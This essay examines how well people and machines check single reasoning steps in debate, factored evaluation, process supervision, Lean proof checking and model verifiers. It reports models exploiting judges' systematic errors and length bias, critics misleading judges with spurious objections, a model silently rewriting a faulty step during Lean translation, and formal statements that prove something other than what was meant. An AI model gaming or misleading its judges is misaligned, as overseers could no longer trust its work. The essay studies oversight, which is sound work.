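*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) comes close to testing how well a judge can check a single step. It examines 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use it. The other twelve debates were about general knowledge, and only one of those failures was a logical error by the judge. Six involved ambiguous questions, and in two the judge considered only the part of the question that the dishonest debater directed it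 to.

The logic debates worked as intended until the judge failed to recognise a flaw that someone had already found. The analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, narrowing a dispute to the right step helps only if the judge can evaluate that step.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three pairs, compared with consultancy, and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not become noticeably more likely to reject correct ones.

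Elasky and colleagues think the critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked much less often once a critic had spoken, and merely summarised the disagreement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but people may well react to a confident critic in the same way.

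Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. This matters for the safety case because they averaged eight verdicts on each answer, which removes much of the judge's random error. Without a critic, the model still learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when it trained on the known answers.

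But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes stopped the critic from explaining a real mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches models to mislead the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which they describe, the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

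More rounds of debate seem to help against this kind of exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model exploited it sooner, but an extra round offset this. The 2026 post *debate with self play best of n optimization* also reports that deeper debates are harder to exploit. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their debaters were not trained to persuade the judge.

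None of these three experiments from 2026 trained debaters on human verdicts. Kenton's judge also ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so even if that judge were reliable, the experiment would not show that debate rewards sound steps.

### Factored evaluation needs every verdict

Factored evaluation is less vulnerable to obfuscated arguments than debate because it sends every step to somebody. If 1,024 people each check one claim in the logical example, one of them will be given the false one. But the others must hardly ever raise a false alarm. To have a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sound argument of that length, they could wrongly reject only about one step in 10,000. If they rejected 5 per cent of sound steps, there would be about 51 false alarms, and the one real fault would be hard to pick out.

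Debate needs only one verdict per dispute, so false alarms on other steps do not add up, but an opponent chooses the step and can pick one that is hard to check. Factored evaluation needs a correct verdict on every step, easy or hard, so a single false alarm can cause a true claim to be rejected. Ought's procedure rejected 14 of 24 true claims about films, although each argument had only about four steps.

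*Amplification* uses the same idea to train a model. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. To save human time, other models learn to imitate the person's part of the work. Irving and colleagues describe amplification as closely related to debate, except that it gives feedback on each step instead of on the whole exchange.

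Amplification can need many more steps than debate. In a debate about the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, one system names a place and the other has to name a better one, so the person makes a single comparison. Amplification with pairwise comparisons needs about ten levels of questions. Amplification also has its own version of obfuscation. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, a question may break down into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Looking at part of the breakdown does not always show whether it is good.

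### What step labels do in training

In process supervision, people also judge individual steps. They label the steps of one model's solutions, usually up to the first mistake, and a second model learns to predict the labels. The second model then scores new solutions, either to choose the best of several or to reward the first model during training. The people who label the steps do not decide whether to accept any particular argument.

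Human judgement affects the result only through the labels. Lightman and colleagues used their labels to train a model that picks the best solution from many attempts. They scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct.

Some labelling errors matter much less in process supervision than in factored evaluation. Irving and colleagues observe that, in general, a model learning from human answers can remove unsystematic errors if it has enough data. Suppose people pass 95 per cent of sound steps and 10 per cent of faulty ones, and their mistakes are random. A model that learns these rates perfectly will give sound steps a score of 0.95 and faulty ones 0.10. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.60 for a sound ten-step solution and 0.06 for the same solution with one faulty step, so the model picks the right one even though the labels contain many errors.

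Random errors can still distort comparisons between solutions of different lengths. With the same error rates, multiplying the step scores gives 0.077 for a sound solution of 50 steps and 0.081 for a solution of five steps with one fault, so the faulty solution ranks slightly higher. More labels from the same people would not change this, because the model has already learned their error rates exactly. The developers would have to adjust the scores for length, or count every step above some threshold as sound.

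Disagreement about where an error begins may do less harm. Suppose half of the labellers blame step 3 and half blame step 4. A model trained on their labels will give step 3 a middling score and step 4 a very low one, because only the labellers who passed step 3 went on to label step 4, and they all rejected it. The product of the step scores is therefore low, as it should be. But if the scores are used to reward individual steps, the model being trained on those rewards gets partial credit for step 3 even if the error is there.

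The scoring model learns people's systematic errors. If 82 per cent of people accept a certain kind of faulty step, the model will learn to score it at about 0.82, however many labels it is trained on. The model that writes the arguments can then earn high rewards by writing such steps more often, as Kenton's model did with its judge's errors. The scoring model therefore needs labels that rank sound steps above every kind of faulty step the writing model could learn to produce. This is close to what debate requires, except that debate has an opponent to point out the fault.

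Labels made by models have replaced some of this human work. One method has a model complete a solution many times from a given step, and gives the step a low score if few attempts reach the known answer. This needs no human labellers, but it measures whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is valid. A false statement that no later line uses would probably pass. Another method asks a model to judge the step.

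Elasky and colleagues say that training for hard-to-verify tasks relies on human experts, model ratings or both. They note that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels describe an earlier version of the model being trained. Model ratings are quicker to produce but less reliable, and a model in training can exploit their errors. They have also not fully replaced human labels, and Wu and colleagues still relied on experts for their labels in 2025. Companies publish little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how many human step labels the leading models still depend on.

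Even perfect labels require written steps, so they cannot cover reasoning that a model does not write down.

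## Letting machines check the steps

Debate, factored evaluation and process supervision all depend on human judgements of single steps, whether people give those judgements directly or a model learns to imitate them. Alternatively, a machine can check the steps. A *proof checker* is a program that tests every inference in a formal proof against fixed rules. A *model verifier* is a language model that reads an argument in ordinary language and looks for errors. Both save labour and avoid some human mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

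### How a proof checker handles one step

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, as Taylor notes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Authors write their definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's language, much as they would write a program. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each proof and, according to the Lean manual, does nothing else. An AI system can write the proof, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust the software that produced it, because the kernel checks it.

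Take line 5 of the proof about multiples of 3, which goes from "3 divides n·n" to "3 divides n". Lean's library contains the rule that a prime dividing a product of two whole numbers divides at least one of them. To use the rule, the author has to name it and supply three things:

- the two whole numbers, which are n and n;
- a proof that 3 is prime;
- a proof that 3 divides n·n.

The kernel checks that each item is exactly what the rule requires. If the step used 4 instead of 3, the author would have no proof that 4 is prime, so the step would fail even when n is 8 and both the premise and the conclusion are true.

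This removes several difficulties that human checkers face. The author cannot leave the warrant unstated, and Lean tracks the definitions and assumptions in effect at each point. In the faulty proof about d, the author has to choose d before introducing x, so setting d to 1/(3x) causes an error. In the argument about the software update, the two meanings of "minor" would need separate definitions, and the last step would fail because it treats them as the same. Fatigue and the believability of a conclusion also don't affect the kernel.

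### Proved, but not what was meant

People still have to read the definitions and the theorem's statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In essence, the formal version is:

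*For every even number n of at least 6, there are primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0.*

On paper, this means that p + q = n. But p, q and n are natural numbers, and in Lean the subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n. If n is 20, for instance, 6 − 20 is 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true, but that statement does not express Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis tried the same pair on 999,998 even numbers using ordinary arithmetic, and it gave the right sum for only one of them, which must be 6.

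Karazoupis set out to mislead, but someone could make this mistake by accident. To catch it, a reader has to know how Lean subtracts. The programmers who misread short pieces of C and Java had the same problem, because they could see all the code but not the rule for interpreting it.

Statements that are too strong are easier to catch than statements that are too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. In the Goldbach example, by contrast, the mistake makes the proof easy. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is not too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

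The amount a person must read to check a theorem's statement varies enormously. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the statement can fit on two if the reader trusts Lean's standard library. Axiom's AI system produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of that theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof exists. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. But if each of the 5,600 lines had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that its reader missed, the chance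 of at least one such mistake would be 43 per cent.

The Lean Language Reference recommends that someone first put the statement in its own file to limit how much a person has to read. The AI system supplies its proof in another file, and a program confirms that the statements and all their definitions match in both files. A person then needs to read only the first file and whatever it relies on. The best person to read it is whoever posed the problem, because they know what they meant. Taylor provides instructions that let any mathematician with access to a leading AI model have their own papers checked this way.

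### What the code with OpenAI's papers proves

About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. The three that it withdrew over a sign error did not. Of the 290 theorems that did have code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. For instance, OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. (The figures don't quite match, since 290 is only 40 per cent of 722.)

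Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may not check the steps of the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the theorem, but it didn't check the faulty step, which wasn't in the code.

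Something similar happened in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the written proof with their closest Lean versions. One written estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while its Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The other differs from its Lean version in formula and method. The theorem is proved either way, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written estimates are wrong. But readers cannot cite the Lean code as a check on those two steps.

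The mismatch matters to a student learning from the written proof, or to anyone using Lean to label written steps for process supervision, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst possible texts, so it does not show that ordinary proofs are hard to translate. The two mismatched estimates are better evidence of a practical problem.

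Proof checkers can also locate errors in reasoning about programs. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to say whether programs were equivalent and support their claims with proofs that software could check. They produced a correct proof in 56.4 per cent of 1,000 attempts, rising to 79.7 per cent when they could revise using the checker's feedback. When a proof reached the right goal but contained a rejected step, the models repaired it in 125 of 159 cases, without a person having to find the faulty step.

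### Models that check ordinary prose

Many arguments have no formal version, so researchers also use language models to check prose. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models check an argument better in parts. One task began with a row of numbers. Each number in the next row was the sum of two neighbours, and so on until only one remained. Half of the puzzles had one wrong digit. A puzzle that starts with eight numbers has 28 additions to check. On these puzzles, Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, scored 49.5 out of 100 when it checked all the additions at once and 98.1 when it checked each one separately. The score combines the share of sound puzzles accepted with the share of errors correctly located. With two starting numbers, there was practically no difference.

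Those additions have obvious premises. For solutions written in prose, Fang, Zhang and colleagues had the model check one paragraph at a time, given all the earlier paragraphs. The table shows a smaller Qwen model's results on a set of mathematics problems. "Selected premises" is the method Mukherjee and colleagues used, in which a model first picks out the earlier steps that the step being checked depends on.

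| What the model checked | Sound solutions accepted | First error correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 95.6% | 33.3% |
| One step with selected premises | 86.9% | 53.9% |
| One paragraph with all earlier text | 89.1% | 61.4% |

Checking in parts located many more errors but also rejected more sound solutions, as expected when a single objection is enough for rejection. Giving the model all the earlier text worked better than selecting premises, perhaps because the selection sometimes missed a premise that was needed. However, Fang's team took the other two rows from published results instead of running those methods. Checking in parts also uses more computation, and using the same extra computation to reread the whole solution might also have improved the results. The experiment tested only models, and people may tire when they have to read a full page of earlier text.

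Sun's strict verifier, from June 2026, provides weaker evidence for checking proofs in parts. It spells out each step's context and premises. It also has to point to a specific error before marking a step as flawed, and then confirm that the error is real. Sun compared it with simpler methods on the same 21 research-level proofs, averaging over three runs.

| Method | Sound proofs accepted, out of 11 | Faulty proofs caught, out of 10 |
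|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's verifier | 8 | 10 |

Spelling out the context and premises changed which mistakes the model made but not how many, since both step-by-step methods classified 18 proofs correctly. One of the unstated conventions that misled the strict verifier was that the diagonal entries of a matrix were positive. Specialists would assume this, but the stated conditions allowed the entries to be zero, and the proof inverted them. Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws. He suspects that its training included public discussion of these proofs.

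Models did less well in a larger test. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 machine-written proofs that experts had labelled. GPT-5.5, an older model than the one Bastounis and colleagues used, accepted 79 per cent of the valid proofs and rejected 73 per cent of the invalid ones. It rejected only 55 per cent of the invalid proofs for reasons that matched the experts'. When it rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, for example about details that mathematicians normally leave out. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38 per cent of the invalid ones.

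Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if it passed every time. On 94 test proofs, this reduced the share of invalid ones accepted from 23 to 15 per cent. If the verifier's mistakes had been independent across runs, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight. The verifier must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes each time, as people often do when they all see the same misleading step.

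### People who see a model's criticism

A model's list of suspected errors may still help a person, because an error can be easier to confirm than to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a verifier called OSVerify that separates these two tasks for this reason. One copy of a model suggests possible errors, and another decides whether each is a substantial error, a minor one or not an error at all. A person could judge the suggested errors instead of the second copy.

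Whether the list helps depends on how the person uses it. Suppose a person working alone catches 70 per cent of faulty proofs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones, while a model with roughly GPT-5.5's error rates catches 73 per cent and wrongly flags 21 per cent. Suppose also that the person accepts 90 per cent of the model's correct objections and 20 per cent of its false ones, and that the two make mistakes independently.

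| How the person uses the model | Faulty proofs caught | Sound proofs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70% | 5% |
| Flags whatever either of them flags | 92% | 25% |
| Checks alone, then examines the model's objections | 90% | 9% |
| Examines only the model's objections | 66% | 4% |

With these numbers, someone who looks only where the model points catches fewer errors than someone with no help. The danger is *anchoring*, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. Someone told that the first error is in step 4 may never examine step 2 properly, and someone told that a proof is correct may barely check it.

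The experts who labelled proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* faced this risk because they could see model-written assessments, error analyses and guesses at the first faulty step. Kong and colleagues told them not to trust this material by default and to rely on their own mathematical judgement. Similar instructions did little for the students judging syllogisms, who were told to ignore what they believed. If the analyses did influence the labels, models that make the same mistakes as those analyses would look more accurate than they are. Comparing labels from experts who had and had not seen the analyses would show how large the effect is. A simpler precaution is to have people record their own verdict before they see the model's.

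Experiments with people are more informative than these calculations. In one, *LeanSide* (2026), students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and software translated each step into Lean, tried to verify it and reported back in words. Sometimes the software silently corrected a student's mistake during translation, such as a missing transpose in a matrix calculation. In 11 cases, students discovered their mistake because the verified statement they got back differed from what they had written. Showing people the translation in words therefore gives them a chance to notice when the machine has checked a different step from the one they wrote.

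Students could also reject a correct warning. One student received a software warning that the norm of a matrix, a measure of its size, was not defined. The student was confident that matrices have norms, and an AI-generated search summary beginning "Yes, you can" seemed to confirm it. A later warning that a matrix cannot equal a single number made the student look again. The summary referred to particular kinds of norm, and the student then accepted the first warning. These observations show how people use such criticism, but not how much it improves accuracy or how many false alarms people believe.

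### Deciding whether to believe the verifier

A person has to decide whether to believe the machine, however good it is. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises this objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

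People can rely on a proof checker partly because they need to trust very little software and can compare separate versions of it. Comparing versions is worthwhile because AI agents have helped expose bugs in Lean's own kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. One, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, comes with a proof that its checking rules are consistent, given standard assumptions about set theory. Another is that kernel translated into a different programming language, to guard against faults in Lean's compiler. A false proof would have to get past all of them. However, every kernel will still accept a misleading statement if it has a valid proof.

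People can measure a model verifier's error rates by testing it on steps with known answers. When experts audited one automatic checker, they found that 8.7 per cent of the proofs it accepted were faulty. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) provides a set of single deduction steps for such tests, each labelled by people as sound or unsound. Language models detected the unsound steps fairly well, and the purely rule-based methods tested did worse. Sadeddine and Suchanek would still prefer methods whose workings people can inspect.

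Such tests need to be large. Sun's verifier caught all ten faulty proofs, but a verifier that misses a quarter of faulty proofs would also catch all ten about one time in 18. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need to test the verifier on about 300 faulty examples and find no misses. A machine can check that many without getting tired, which makes it easier to test than a person. But the results apply only to similar steps. A verifier's training data may include public test questions, and an AI system trying to get a false claim accepted will look for steps unlike those in the test. An answer key from human experts may also contain the errors that both people and models tend to miss. Formal proofs can supply more reliable answers, but only for mathematics and some kinds of program.

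### Arguments with no formal check

Most arguments outside mathematics and programming have premises that no proof checker can verify. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about a film follows from five assumptions, but not that a reviewer who writes "kids" means people in their twenties. Medical diagnoses, legal arguments, historical claims and the case that an AI system is safe to deploy also depend on such premises. Even in physics, a checker can verify the solution of an equation but not that the equation describes a particular bridge.

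Software lies in between. A proof checker can establish that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification. If the specification doesn't mention refunds, a program that ignores them can pass. In the debate about a change to a program, a checker could verify Alice's trace of the function line by line, but somebody would still have to find out which version of the library was running.
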